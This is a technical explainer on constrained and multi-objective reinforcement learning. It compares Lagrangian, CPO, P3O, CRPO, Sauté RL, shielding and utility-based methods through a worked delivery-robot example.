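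In the combined reward, a step in the centre is worth 1 and a step in each side room is worth that room's multiplier. If both multipliers are below 1, the agent returns to the centre whenever it can and spends half its time there. If one multiplier is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in that room forever. If both equal 1, all three rooms are worth the same and every policy is optimal, so the correct multipliers don't determine which policy the agent should follow.

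Calvo-Fullana and colleagues argue that such cases are widespread. The ordinary decision process with reward r − λc always has a deterministic optimal policy, and the CMDP's solution is also optimal for that process when λ is correct. Many CMDPs require a randomised policy, so several policies must tie at the correct λ in those problems. If a deterministic policy is optimal for the CMDP and no other policy ties with it, the loop can converge to it.

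### What the theory guarantees

Reversing the order of π and λ assumes that the minimum of the dual function equals the best constrained return. In general the minimum can be higher, and the difference is called the duality gap. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero for CMDPs if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy has a cost strictly below the limit (Slater's condition).

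The result is not obvious, because return is not a concave function of the policy, and non-concave problems often have a duality gap. The proof works with occupancy measures. If we average the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different limits, we get the occupancy measure of another policy, whose return and cost are the averages of the original two. The best return, plotted against the limit, is therefore a concave curve. At any point on the curve, a straight line touches it and never goes below it, and the slope of that line is the optimal λ. For the robot, the curve is a straight line from a return of 6 at a limit of 0.01 to a return of 10 at 0.2, with slope 21.05.

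Slater's condition keeps the slope finite. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, use the bound

λ* ≤ (best return − return of a strictly safe policy) / (safety margin of that policy)

For the robot's slow route, this gives 0.84/0.04, or about 21. When even the safest policy barely meets the limit, the margin is tiny and the weight on safety can be very large.

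The proof also depends on being able to mix policies. If the robot must always take the same route, its best return within the limit is 6, but the dual function's minimum is still 6.84, a gap of 0.84. Neural network policies fall between these two cases. Paternain and colleagues show that the gap shrinks in proportion to the network's error in representing arbitrary policies, but they concede that most networks in use output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions, which means those networks cannot represent every mix.

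A duality gap can also appear when the agent must prepare for the worst of several possible environments. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the gap is positive when the transition probabilities are uncertain and zero when they are known exactly.

Paternain and colleagues tested their theory in a grid world with two bridges. The shorter path crosses an unsafe bridge, which the agent must avoid with 99% probability. The duality gap effectively vanished when they computed the best path exactly for each λ, and closed more slowly when they took a single policy gradient step instead. The agent learned to use the safe bridge in both cases, but it could not learn the task with a very coarse representation of the policy.

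With zero duality gap, the loop can find the right return and the right λ but, as the robot shows, not necessarily the right policy. Many convergence results for Lagrangian methods concern an average over all the policies seen in training, and Ding and colleagues object that such averages hide oscillation and violations in the individual policies. One way to use the average policy is to store every policy from training and pick one at random for each episode. This works for the robot, but storing thousands of large networks is impractical, and averaging the networks' parameters does not average their behaviour.

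Developers usually deploy the last policy from training, called the last iterate. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) makes this point about language models, which developers also train with Lagrangian methods. A guarantee about the average may not hold for the last iterate.

### PID control of the multiplier

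Trained agents also oscillate because a neural network policy takes time to respond to λ. Stooke and colleagues analysed this lag with control theory, which engineers use to design devices such as thermostats. The standard update adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. λ keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks only when the cost has come back down to the limit. The penalty is then strongest just when the agent no longer needs it, and the cost falls well below the limit. λ then declines, the cost climbs back, and the cycle repeats.

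The robot shows the effect if it changes its mix gradually, by following the gradient, rather than jumping to the best route. Let x be the difference between its current share of fast trips and the optimal 21%. With small steps and a policy learning rate of 1, the two updates together give

x″ = −0.19² K_I x

where K_I is the step size for λ and x″ is the acceleration of x. This is the equation of a frictionless spring, which swings for ever.

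Stooke and colleagues add two terms to the multiplier, so that it becomes

λ = max(0, K_P (J_c − d) + K_I × (accumulated violation) + K_D × (latest increase in J_c))

Engineers call this proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. The proportional term responds immediately to the current violation. The derivative term responds to a rising cost before it reaches the limit, and is zero when the cost is falling. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the standard method. For the gradual robot, the proportional term adds −0.19² K_P x′ to the equation, where x′ is how fast the mix is changing. This acts as friction, so the swings die out and the mix settles at 21%. PID control cannot help the robot in the table, because that robot jumps to a pure route whatever λ is.

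Stooke and colleagues tested the method on Safety Gym tasks, in which simulated robots move towards goals among hazards. With the standard update, costs overshot or oscillated in most environments. Proportional control removed most of the oscillation for a four-legged robot, and over a wide range of settings it kept returns high while reducing violations. In one example, adding derivative control removed the overshoot that remained with proportional control alone.

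Later evidence on PID control is mixed. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between it and a standard Lagrangian method, even after much tuning, and neither converged on a task with a robotic arm. In a car navigation task, PID control had a lower average cost during training than the standard method (13.7 against 16.7), but its costliest 1% of episodes had costs of at least 83, against 64 for the standard method. In a small test by Ding and colleagues, PID control avoided oscillation but ended with a return far below the best.

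PID control is also difficult to tune. *PPO-EAL* (2026) criticises its sensitivity to three settings and instead adds a quadratic term to the Lagrangian, an older way of damping the same oscillation. It reports improvements over existing methods. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a different controller, active disturbance rejection control, and reports better constraint satisfaction and a shorter lag than existing methods, with competitive reward. PID control seems a sensible default when training shows slow swings in cost, though not a reliable fix for them.

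### Making the last policy converge

Another approach changes the problem slightly so that no ties remain. Ding and colleagues add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy is, and a small term that pulls λ towards zero. The effect of the entropy bonus is easy to see on the robot. With a bonus of weight 1, the best share of fast trips at a given λ is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(4 − 0.19λ)))

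The share now falls smoothly as λ rises, instead of jumping from 1 to 0 at λ = 21.05. With the same step size of 50, and without the pull on λ, the loop settles at λ ≈ 28 and p ≈ 21%, so the last policy is the optimal mix. In larger problems the bonus also encourages randomness where it doesn't help, so the policy's return is slightly lower than it could be. Ding and colleagues prove that the last policy comes within any chosen error ε of the best return and of the limit, but the guaranteed convergence is very slow, with the number of iterations growing as 1/ε⁶. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves that the last policy converges for a similar scheme with any number of constraints, assuming each policy's value is known exactly.

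Optimistic updates are faster in theory. The robot's Lagrangian, in terms of the share p of fast trips, is

6 + 4p + 0.04λ − 0.19pλ

and the product pλ makes the two updates chase each other in circles. Li and colleagues explain this with a simpler problem of the same type, in which one player changes x to increase the product xy and the other changes y to decrease it. Each round, x increases by αy while y decreases by αx. The solution is at zero, but each round multiplies the distance from it by √(1 + α²). With α = 0.1, the players spiral outward by 0.5% per round.

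In the optimistic version, each player first takes a trial step using the gradient from the previous trial point. It then goes back and takes the real step using the gradient at the new trial point. The trial point lies further round the circle, where the gradient points slightly inward, so the spiral contracts. Ding and colleagues prove that the last policy converges in a number of iterations that grows only with the square of log(1/ε). This requires that all optimal policies have the same state-visit frequencies and that episodes can start in any state. In their experiment, optimistic updates barely oscillated and reached the highest return of the four methods. The last policy of a standard method violated the constraint.

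If training uses a slightly stricter limit, both of their methods can also guarantee that the last policy meets the original limit exactly. For large neural networks, Li and colleagues show only that the last policy ends up near the optimum, at a distance that depends on estimation error and on what the network can represent.

### Keeping the multiplier running after training

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make use of the switching. They give the policy λ as an input alongside the state and train it on many values of λ, so that it learns the best behaviour for each. After training, the agent keeps updating λ as it runs, and its behaviour changes accordingly. They prove that the agent then meets every requirement on average over the long run, with probability 1, and that its reward is close to the best possible when the step size is small.

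λ keeps a running record of past violations. If the delivery robot updated λ after every trip with a step size of 50, each collision would add 47.5 and each clean trip would subtract 2.5, down to a minimum of zero. After a collision, the robot would take the slow route for a while and then gradually return to the fast one.

A policy that takes λ as an input does not have to relearn when λ changes, which shortens the lag. In the three-room problem, a standard method's multiplier for one side room passed 1 at around iteration 382,000, but its policy switched only at around iteration 390,000, and violations built up in between. The policy with λ as an input switched immediately. In a larger test, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and it met all four requirements in each of 100 runs.

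The scheme has two drawbacks for safety. The agent must be able to observe its costs during deployment as well as training. The guarantee also covers only the long-run average, so it does not stop a robot that starts with λ at zero from taking the fast route until its first collision.

### Violations during training and the choice of step size

A Lagrangian method responds to violations only after they happen, so an agent that starts with λ = 0 typically breaks the limit early in training. The robot in the table breaks it for three iterations, and would break it for 29 with a step size of 5. Stooke and colleagues point out that convergence proofs have relied on updating λ more slowly than the policy, which allows many violations before the penalty takes full effect.

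Starting with a high λ causes the opposite problem. If the robot began at λ = 100 with a step size of 50, it would take the slow route for 40 iterations before trying the fast one. That protects pedestrians, but an agent that still has to learn its task may learn little under such a heavy penalty. In *RECREG* (2026), the PPO-Lagrangian settings include a starting λ of 10 or 100, a step size of 0.01 and a maximum λ of 100. A maximum prevents extreme penalties, but if it is below the λ needed to enforce the limit, the agent never learns to meet the limit.

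Large steps shorten the initial violations but can harm learning. When Stooke and colleagues raised the step size for the four-legged robot, cost oscillations shrank and eventually disappeared, but returns fell. At a high setting, the relative weight on cost jumped between its extremes, so the agent alternated between learning almost only the task and learning almost only safety. Proportional control allowed a moderate step size with few violations.

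The right step size also depends on the scale of the rewards. If all rewards are ten times larger, the λ needed to enforce the constraint is also ten times larger and takes about ten times as long to reach. The designer no longer has to guess the weight but still has to choose its step size, which may not carry over from one task to the next. Stooke and colleagues reduce this dependence by rescaling the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient. In their test, training was then almost identical whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

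### When no policy meets the limit

Suppose the firm sets the robot's limit at 0.005 collisions per trip. Even the slow route exceeds this limit by 0.005, so with a step size of 50, each iteration on the slow route adds 0.25 to λ. The multiplier grows without bound, and the dual function has no minimum. In PPO-Lagrangian, the weight on the reward advantage, 1/(1 + λ), shrinks towards zero, and the agent in effect trains only to reduce cost. If λ has a maximum, the method ends up applying a fixed penalty at that maximum.

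Minimising cost is a reasonable fallback for the robot, which takes the slow route. In other tasks the agent may stop doing anything useful, and the designer cannot easily tell why, because λ keeps rising whether the limit is unachievable or the agent has not yet learned how to meet it. In small problems, the designer can find out whether the limit is achievable by minimising cost alone. With a neural network, this check is conclusive only if it finds a policy that meets the limit, since failing to find one may only mean that training fell short.

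## Enforcing limits without a learned multiplier

A Lagrangian method reacts late because its multiplier λ rises only after the measured cost exceeds the limit. Several other families of algorithms try to avoid this lag. Some predict the updated policy's cost before making each update, and one adds the remaining safety budget to what the agent observes. Filters check each action before the agent takes it.

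### Constrained updates: CPO and FOCOPS

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the 2017 algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, treats every update as a small constrained problem. Starting from the current policy π_k, it looks for the policy π that maximises

E[ A_r(s, a) ]

subject to

J_c(π_k) + E[ A_c(s, a) ] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

D(π, π_k) ≤ δ

The averages are taken over the states that π_k visits and the actions that π would take there. The left side of the first condition predicts the new policy's cost using only data that the old policy collected. The second condition limits D, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the action probabilities change. The policies that satisfy this second condition make up the trust region.

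Suppose the delivery robot initially takes the fast route on 1% of its trips, and the limit is 0.05 collisions per trip. Each CPO update raises the fast-route share as far as the trust region allows, until the share reaches 21% and the predicted collision rate reaches the limit. The share then stays at 21% instead of cycling as it does in the Lagrangian version.

The prediction is exact here because the robot makes only one decision per trip. With two decisions, the prediction can be wrong. Suppose a robot turns into a shortcut on 10% of trips, speeds on 10% of the trips through the shortcut, and has a collision whenever it speeds. Its average cost is 0.01 per trip. If an update raises both probabilities to 20%, CPO's formula (without discounting) adds 0.01 for each change and predicts 0.03. The true cost is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The formula undercounts the extra speeding because it uses the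 old 10% chance of entering the shortcut. If both probabilities rise only to 11%, the prediction is 0.012 and the true cost is 0.0121. CPO keeps its steps small to limit this error.

Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on the error. If the current policy is within the limit, the cost of the next one is at most

d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy has in any state. The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the extra term is 1,400ε, so an ε of just 0.01 would allow a cost 14 above the limit. A stricter update, which adds a penalty for divergence to the predicted cost, would guarantee compliance, but its steps are very small when γ is close to 1. CPO gives up that guarantee for larger steps. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), which aims to keep every state within a limit with high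 probability, makes the same compromise.

Neural networks weaken the guarantee further. CPO replaces the reward and cost terms with straight-line approximations and the divergence with a quadratic one. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* lists these approximations as one source of error, along with sampling noise and the approximate inversion of a very large matrix. To compensate, CPO shortens each step until the sampled estimates satisfy both conditions. If the policy is so far over the limit that no step within the trust region can fix it, CPO takes a step aimed only at reducing cost. Achiam and colleagues also add to the cost a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon, as a safety margin. In their tests, this margin made up for almost all of the approximation error.

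CPO does use multipliers to solve the small optimization problem in each update, but it computes them from scratch each time, so they cannot lag behind the policy.

FOCOPS, the algorithm in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, avoids the approximations and the matrix. It first ignores the network and writes down the best policy for the same small problem:

π*(a | s) ∝ π_k(a | s) · exp( (A_r(s, a) − λA_c(s, a)) / τ )

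The temperature τ controls how far π* moves from π_k. Ordinary gradient descent then brings the network close to π*, skipping states where the policy has already moved too far. For the delivery robot, each update multiplies the odds of the fast route by exp((4 − 0.19λ)/τ), so the mix of routes stops changing when λ reaches 21.05.

Computing the exact λ and τ is impractical in large problems, so FOCOPS keeps τ fixed and adjusts λ with the same rule as a Lagrangian method. In practice, it resembles a Lagrangian method with a more careful policy step more than it resembles CPO, and its λ can lag as it does in Lagrangian methods.

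A more recent variant, C-TRPO (2025), builds the limit into the measure of distance between policies. According to *CSPO*, this makes updates conservative but stable near the limit. Like CPO, it reduces only the cost when the current policy is unsafe.

### A penalty with a kink: P3O

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turn the constrained update into an unconstrained one. Their algorithm, P3O, maximises PPO's usual reward objective minus

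κ · max(0, predicted cost − d)

The penalty is zero when the predicted cost is within the limit. If there are several limits, the objective has one penalty term for each.

The kink at the limit makes this penalty different from a fixed penalty on all cost. At κ = 30, which is above the delivery robot's break-even weight of about 21, the robot gains from extra fast trips up to the limit and loses from them beyond it, so it settles at exactly 21% fast trips. A fixed penalty of 30 also applies below the limit, so it would keep the robot on the slow route every time.

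Zhang and colleagues prove that the penalised and constrained problems have the same solutions if κ is at least as large as the largest optimal Lagrange multiplier. A smooth penalty lacks this property. If the penalty were κ times the square of the excess, the robot would exceed its limit by about 10.5/κ, so even with κ = 1,000 it would have 0.06 collisions per trip.

However, nobody knows the largest multiplier in advance, and it changes with the scale of the rewards, just as the right fixed weight does. Setting κ extremely high doesn't solve this, because P3O relies on the same kind of prediction as CPO and the worst-case error grows in proportion to κ. Zhang and colleagues suggest either raising κ gradually within each update, up to a maximum, or rescaling the advantages to a standard range. With rescaling, a single κ worked well across their tasks.

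Later work uses the same method and has the same tuning problem. *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* (2025) trains a humanoid's walking policy with a separate, tunable κ for each cost. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), which approximates C-TRPO with a P3O-style penalty, also requires the designer to set the weight, and raises or lowers it on a schedule.

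P3O can start from a policy that breaks the limit and needs no separate recovery step. But if no policy can meet the limit, the penalty always applies, and P3O becomes a fixed-penalty method with weight κ.

### Switching between reward and cost: CRPO

The simplest rule, from *CRPO* (Xu, Lang and Lan, 2020), uses no weight. Before each update, the algorithm estimates every cost and compares it with its limit plus a small tolerance η. If all costs are within these bounds, the algorithm takes one step to increase the reward. If any cost exceeds its bound, the algorithm takes one step to reduce one such cost and ignores the reward. Any standard policy optimiser can take these steps, and the first policy need not be safe.

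CRPO reacts as soon as a cost crosses its limit and returns to the task once the cost is back within it, whereas a Lagrangian method has to wait for λ to rise and fall. Xu and colleagues prove that after T updates, the shortfall in reward and the excess cost are both at most proportional to 1/√T, plus an approximation error when the policy is a neural network. The Lagrangian analysis they compare with gives a bound on excess cost proportional to 1/T^¼. Halving this part of the bound therefore takes four times as many updates with CRPO and sixteen times as many with the Lagrangian method.

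This guarantee covers a policy drawn at random from all those that passed the test during training, but not the last policy or the ones that failed. Near the limit, reward steps and cost steps tend to undo each other. If no policy can pass, CRPO takes only cost steps and returns no policy, so the failure is at least visible.

### The remaining budget as an observation: Sauté RL

CPO, FOCOPS, P3O and CRPO all limit an average, so a policy can meet the limit by favouring safety from some starting positions and the task from others. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) reports that both CPO and a Lagrangian method did this in a task where a robot balances a double pendulum.

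Sauté RL requires every episode to stay within its budget with probability 1. It adds the remaining budget z to the state, starting at z₀ = d and updating it at each step:

zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ) / γ

Dividing by γ accounts for discounting, since later costs count for less. The agent receives its normal reward while z is at least zero, and −n at every step once z is negative. Because these changes affect only the environment, any ordinary algorithm can train the agent.

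When Sootla and colleagues removed z from the observation in the pendulum task, the agent left much of its budget unused and performed worse. Training with random starting budgets between 5 and 100 produced a single policy that worked for different budgets, so an operator could tighten the limit without retraining.

In theory, with an infinite n, an optimal policy that avoids infinite loss never exceeds the cost limit. With a finite n, exceeding the limit incurs a fixed penalty, and the designer again has to choose its size. In the pendulum task, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with unusually high costs, but some reappeared at values of 10,000 and above, probably for numerical reasons. In a more complex navigation task, a few episodes still exceeded the limit.

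The requirement may also be impossible to meet, as it is for the delivery robot, because both of its routes carry some risk. Sauté RL does not prevent violations during training, but *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) reduces them by changing the starting budget as training proceeds.

### Filters on single actions

A filter between the policy and the environment blocks or replaces any action that could lead to harm, so the policy can be anything, including an untrained network.

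In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) build such a filter, called a shield, before training begins. The designer supplies a simplified model of the environment and writes the safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". An algorithm then treats safety as a game against the environment and finds all the states from which the agent can follow the rules forever, even if the environment makes the worst possible move at every turn. The shield either gives the agent a list of actions that keep it within these states or replaces the agent's chosen action only if that action is unsafe.

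A car heading for a cliff shows why the shield has to plan ahead. Suppose the car is ten cells from the edge at speed 4. At each step it can speed up by one, hold its speed or slow down by one, and then it moves as many cells as its new speed. If it holds its speed, it will be six cells from the edge and need 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 cells to stop, which takes it to the edge. If it brakes now, it will have seven cells left and need only three to stop. The shield therefore forces it to brake while it is still ten cells from the edge.

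Safety layers and barrier functions apply the same idea to continuous actions such as motor torques. A safety layer, which Kushwaha and colleagues list as one way to enforce a robot's torque limits, replaces the proposed action with the nearest one that satisfies the constraint. A barrier function h(s) is positive at safe states and falls to zero at the boundary. The filter permits only actions that satisfy

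h(s′) ≥ (1 − α) h(s)

with α between 0 and 1. If h is 10 and α is 0.2, the next value must be at least 8, and the one after that at least 6.4. The agent can approach the boundary but has to slow down as it does so. For the car, h has to take account of speed as well as distance.

### What a filter has to know

To build a filter, a designer needs to know which states are dangerous and what each action could lead to, but doesn't need the probabilities or a detailed simulation. Alshiekh's shield works with a coarse model with a limited number of states, provided the model is conservative, meaning it includes everything the real environment might do. If the car's brakes are weaker than the model assumes, the shield will let the car reach states from which it cannot stop, and the guarantee no longer holds.

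This knowledge lets a filter guarantee more than a limit on expected cost. CPO and the Lagrangian methods learn about costs from samples, so an agent that starts with no knowledge has to collide before it can learn what causes collisions. Alshiekh and colleagues note that exploration can avoid every undesirable state only with outside knowledge. A filter has that knowledge from the start and checks the worst case for every action, so it can protect every step of every episode, during and after training.

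Filters that rely on a model are often very restrictive. For a robot in a crowd, a model that includes everything people might do could rule out moving at all. Rao and colleagues add that filters usually intervene only near the boundary, which causes jerky behaviour when the policy keeps trying to cross it. Filters that correct continuous actions also have to compute each correction while the agent is running. Some researchers instead learn the filter from data with a safety critic, which removes the need for a model but also loses the certainty it provided.

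### Comparing the families

| Method | When it enforces the limit | What the limit covers | Needs a model? | If the limit cannot be met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian | By the end of training, if it converges | Expected cost | No | λ grows and cost dominates training |
| CPO | Approximately, at every update from a safe start | Expected cost | No | Takes steps that only reduce cost |
| FOCOPS | Approximately, once λ has adjusted | Expected cost | No | λ grows, up to any maximum |
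| P3O | Approximately, if κ is large enough | Expected cost | No | Acts as a fixed penalty κ |
| CRPO | At the end, for a randomly chosen policy that passed | Expected cost, within a tolerance | No | Only reduces cost and returns no policy |
| Sauté RL | At the end of training | Total cost of every episode, in theory | No | Penalises overspending by n |
| Filters | During training and use | Every step, if the model is right | Yes | No action passes, so the designer must relax the rules or supply a fallback |

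For harm that must never happen, a filter is the best choice wherever a trustworthy model exists. The choice among methods that need no model is less clear. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) found that none of seven methods was best across its tasks. A designer can also combine a filter with one of these methods. A car's filter could enforce a minimum distance from pedestrians at every step, while a limit on expected cost keeps the average amount of hard braking acceptable, since hard braking is unpleasant but rarely dangerous.

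## Safety as one of several objectives

A filter or a cost limit requires the designer to decide in advance how much harm is acceptable. Multi-objective reinforcement learning can postpone that decision. The agent receives a separate reward for each objective, and a rule compares them. The rule can trade safety against task performance, always put safety first, or put safety first only until it reaches a set level.

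### Vector rewards and Pareto-optimal policies

A multi-objective Markov decision process has the usual states, actions and transitions, but the reward at each step is a vector with one number per objective. With one task objective and one safety objective, the reward is (r_task, r_safety), where r_safety can simply be minus the cost. The expected return of a policy is then a vector too:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ] = (J_task(π), J_safety(π))

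Vectors, unlike numbers, have no natural order. The delivery robot's fast route has returns of (10, −0.2) and the slow route (6, −0.01), so each is better on one objective. A third route with returns of (5, −0.05) would be worse than the slow route on both, so there would be no reason to take it. The slow route dominates the third, meaning that it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it, and the Pareto-optimal policies form the Pareto front.

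A Pareto-optimal policy can be unsafe. The fast route has one collision in five trips, but it is still Pareto-optimal because no other route yields as much reward.

To choose among Pareto-optimal policies, the designer needs a utility function u, which turns the vector into a single number. This step is called scalarisation, and a weighted sum is the simplest example. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) points out that people often cannot state their utility function beforehand. A reservoir operator, for example, has to balance irrigation, flood risk and hydropower for groups who disagree about how much each matters. In such cases an algorithm can learn a set of policies with different trade-offs, and the people affected can choose after seeing what each policy achieves.

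A designer who guesses the weights in advance can also miss better policies. Hayes and colleagues compare two studies of a wet clutch, which the controller has to engage quickly and smoothly. The earlier study used a single reward and got acceptable results. The later one tried several utility functions and found better policies.

### What a weighted sum cannot find

Suppose an agent has three policies, with the following task and safety returns in every episode:

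| Policy | Task | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

None of the three dominates another. If the task has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, A scores 10w, B scores 10(1 − w), and C scores 4 for every w. Since either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, A or B always scores at least 5, so maximizing the weighted sum never selects C. As w rises from 0 to 1, the choice switches directly from B to A.

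On a graph of the two returns, C lies below the straight line from A to B. Maximizing a weighted sum of the returns finds only policies on the convex hull, the outer edge of the plotted points, so it misses any compromise below such a line, however finely the weights are searched.

Whether this matters depends on whether the agent may randomise. If it tosses a coin before each episode to choose between A and B, its average returns are (5, 5), which dominates C. According to Hayes and colleagues, mixing the policies that weighted sums find can match every Pareto-optimal trade-off in average returns. A designer who cares only about averages therefore loses nothing by missing C, but every episode of the mixture scores zero on one of the objectives.

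### Utility of the average and utility of each episode

Suppose the designer's utility is the lower of the two returns, u = min(task, safety). There are two ways to apply it:

Scalarised expected returns: u( E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ] )

Expected scalarised returns: E[ u( Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ) ]

The first formula averages the returns over episodes and then applies the utility function, so the coin-toss mixture scores 5 and C scores 4. The second applies the utility function to each episode and then averages the results, so the mixture scores 0 and C scores 4. If the utility function is a weighted sum, the two formulas always give the same score.

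Hayes and colleagues illustrate the choice with a daily commute. If an employer tolerates occasional lateness, early days can make up for late ones, so the average matters. If the employer fines every late arrival, the commuter has to consider each journey separately. The same applies to a patient who will undergo a treatment only once.

Most safety problems require judging each episode separately, because a careful episode does not undo the harm of a reckless one. A limit on expected cost constrains only the average across episodes, whereas chance constraints and CVaR limits specifically address high-cost episodes.

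Learning is harder when utility is applied to each episode. Standard algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which lets the agent ignore past rewards because they add the same constant to every option. With a non-linear utility function, past rewards can change which option is best. Suppose utility is the lower of two reward totals, and an agent that has collected (6, 0) so far can finish with either (3, 3) or (0, 5). Ignoring past rewards, (3, 3) is better. But the totals would be (9, 3) and (6, 5), so the agent should take (0, 5). It can make this choice only if it remembers what it has collected, for instance as part of the state, as Sauté RL does with the remaining budget.

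Learned averages can also mislead the agent. For example, an agent may enter a room from which it can follow only A or B. Both have a utility of 0, so if it breaks ties at random, it chooses each about half the time, and its critic learns an average of (5, 5) for the room. The room then looks better than C, although every episode that passes through it has a utility of 0. *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this problem value function interference.

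### Strict priority for safety

Under a lexicographic ordering, the agent compares policies the way a dictionary compares words, by the first letter and then by the second only if the first letters match. With safety first, policy π is better than π′ if

J_safety(π) > J_safety(π′), or

J_safety(π) = J_safety(π′) and J_task(π) > J_task(π′)

This ordering selects B from among A, B and C. The delivery robot always takes the slow route or, if it is allowed to refuse trips, never leaves the depot.

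The ordering also works badly with learned estimates. Suppose two actions are equally safe, with a true safety value of −0.01, but the critic estimates −0.0101 for one and −0.0099 for the other. The agent takes the second action even if the first earns ten times the reward. Noisy estimates are almost never exactly equal, so the task reward almost never affects the choice. The usual remedy is to treat safety values within some tolerance as equal, but then the designer has to choose the tolerance.

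### Priority up to a threshold

A thresholded lexicographic ordering replaces the safety return with

min( J_safety(π), t )

where t is a level that the designer considers safe enough. All policies at or above t now tie on safety, and the task reward decides among them. With t = 4, policies B and C tie, and C wins because it earns more task reward. A threshold can therefore select the compromise that no weighted sum can.

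When some policy reaches the threshold, this ordering has the same best policies as a CMDP with the corresponding limit. A delivery robot with a threshold of −0.05 takes the fast route on 21% of trips, as before. The two methods differ when no policy reaches the threshold. At −0.005, for example, the CMDP has no solution, but the ordering still selects the slow route because it is the safest available.

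Small errors matter most near the threshold. Suppose the threshold t is −0.1, and a fast action has a true safety value of −0.09 and a task value of 10, while a slow action has values of −0.02 and 6. The fast action is correct. If the critic underestimates its safety by 0.02, the action fails the threshold and the agent loses 4 points of reward. With a weighted sum and a weight of 21 on safety, the same error would change the action's score by only 0.42. Overestimating safety can make a dangerous action look acceptable. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (Ding et al., 2025) examines why methods of this type often fail to find the best policy when outcomes are random.

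### How a limit differs from an objective

An objective rewards every improvement in safety, whereas a limit rewards improvements only until the agent meets it. Suppose two routes both earn a reward of 6, one with 0.05 collisions per trip and the other with none. Under a limit of 0.05 collisions per trip, the agent may take either route. A weighted sum or a strict ordering of the objectives selects the route without collisions.

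A limit on harm gives the agent no incentive to reduce harm further once it meets the limit, even when doing so would not lower its reward. It also lets the agent cause as much harm as the limit permits for a tiny gain in reward. This is acceptable when harm below the limit does not matter, as with motor torque well within the manufacturer's rating, but harder to accept for collisions with people.

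Adding a third level to the ordering prevents harm that brings no extra reward. The agent first meets the safety threshold, then maximises the task reward, and finally chooses the safest of any policies that remain tied. To stop the agent from causing more harm within the limit for tiny gains in reward, the designer also has to penalise harm below the limit, for example by adding a small fixed penalty.

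### Soft maximin and SFELLA

A concave utility function gives safety more weight as safety gets worse, without a sharp threshold. The extreme case is maximin, which looks only at the worst objective, like the function min(task, safety). In *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021), the goal is a softer version that still responds to the other objectives. Its main proposal is split-function exp-log loss aversion (SFELLA), which transforms each objective's value x and then adds up the results:

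f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x > 0

f(x) = 1 − exp(−x) if x ≤ 0

SFELLA gives further gains less and less weight and further losses exponentially more. It scores A and B at 2.40 each and C at 3.22, so the compromise, C, ranks above both. The coin-toss mixture scores 3.58 if SFELLA transforms its average returns, but 2.40 if it transforms the returns of each episode.

SFELLA gives safety no formal priority, and its choices are sensitive to the scale used to record harm. Suppose an agent can earn 20 without damage or 30 with a damage value of −1. A plain sum scores these actions 20 and 29, so it favours the harmful one. SFELLA scores them 3.04 and 1.72, so it favours the harmless one. It tolerates changes in the scale of large positive rewards because its logarithm turns multiplication into the addition of a near-constant. If all task rewards are 100 times larger, the harmless action still scores higher,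 by 7.60 to 6.29. But if someone records the same damage as −0.1, the harmful action scores higher, by 3.33 to 3.04.

With many objectives, a cautious utility function can leave the agent unable to act, because every action may be bad for at least one objective. Smith and colleagues suggest asking a human for help whenever the utility function rules out an action that the agent would have chosen using a plain sum of the objectives, and no other usable plan remains.

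### Low-impact agents

Researchers have tested these rules on low-impact agents, which should complete a task without disturbing their surroundings unnecessarily. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021), in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, derive the safety reward from the change in a potential Φ:

r_impact = Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ measures how undisturbed the environment is. It could be, for example, the negative of the number of bottles on the floor, so that dropping a bottle gives a reward of −1 and picking it up gives +1. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the final potential minus the initial potential, so the agent is penalized only for damage that remains at the end. The designer also need not write a new safety reward for each task.

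Vamplew and colleagues gave their agents the task reward and the impact reward, and judged them by a hidden performance score that also counted lasting damage. For comparison, they trained an ordinary Q-learning agent on the task reward alone. They tried several orderings and found that noisy value estimates interfere with non-linear action selection, a problem they say nobody had reported before. Their best rule first brought the impact reward up to a threshold and then maximised the task reward.

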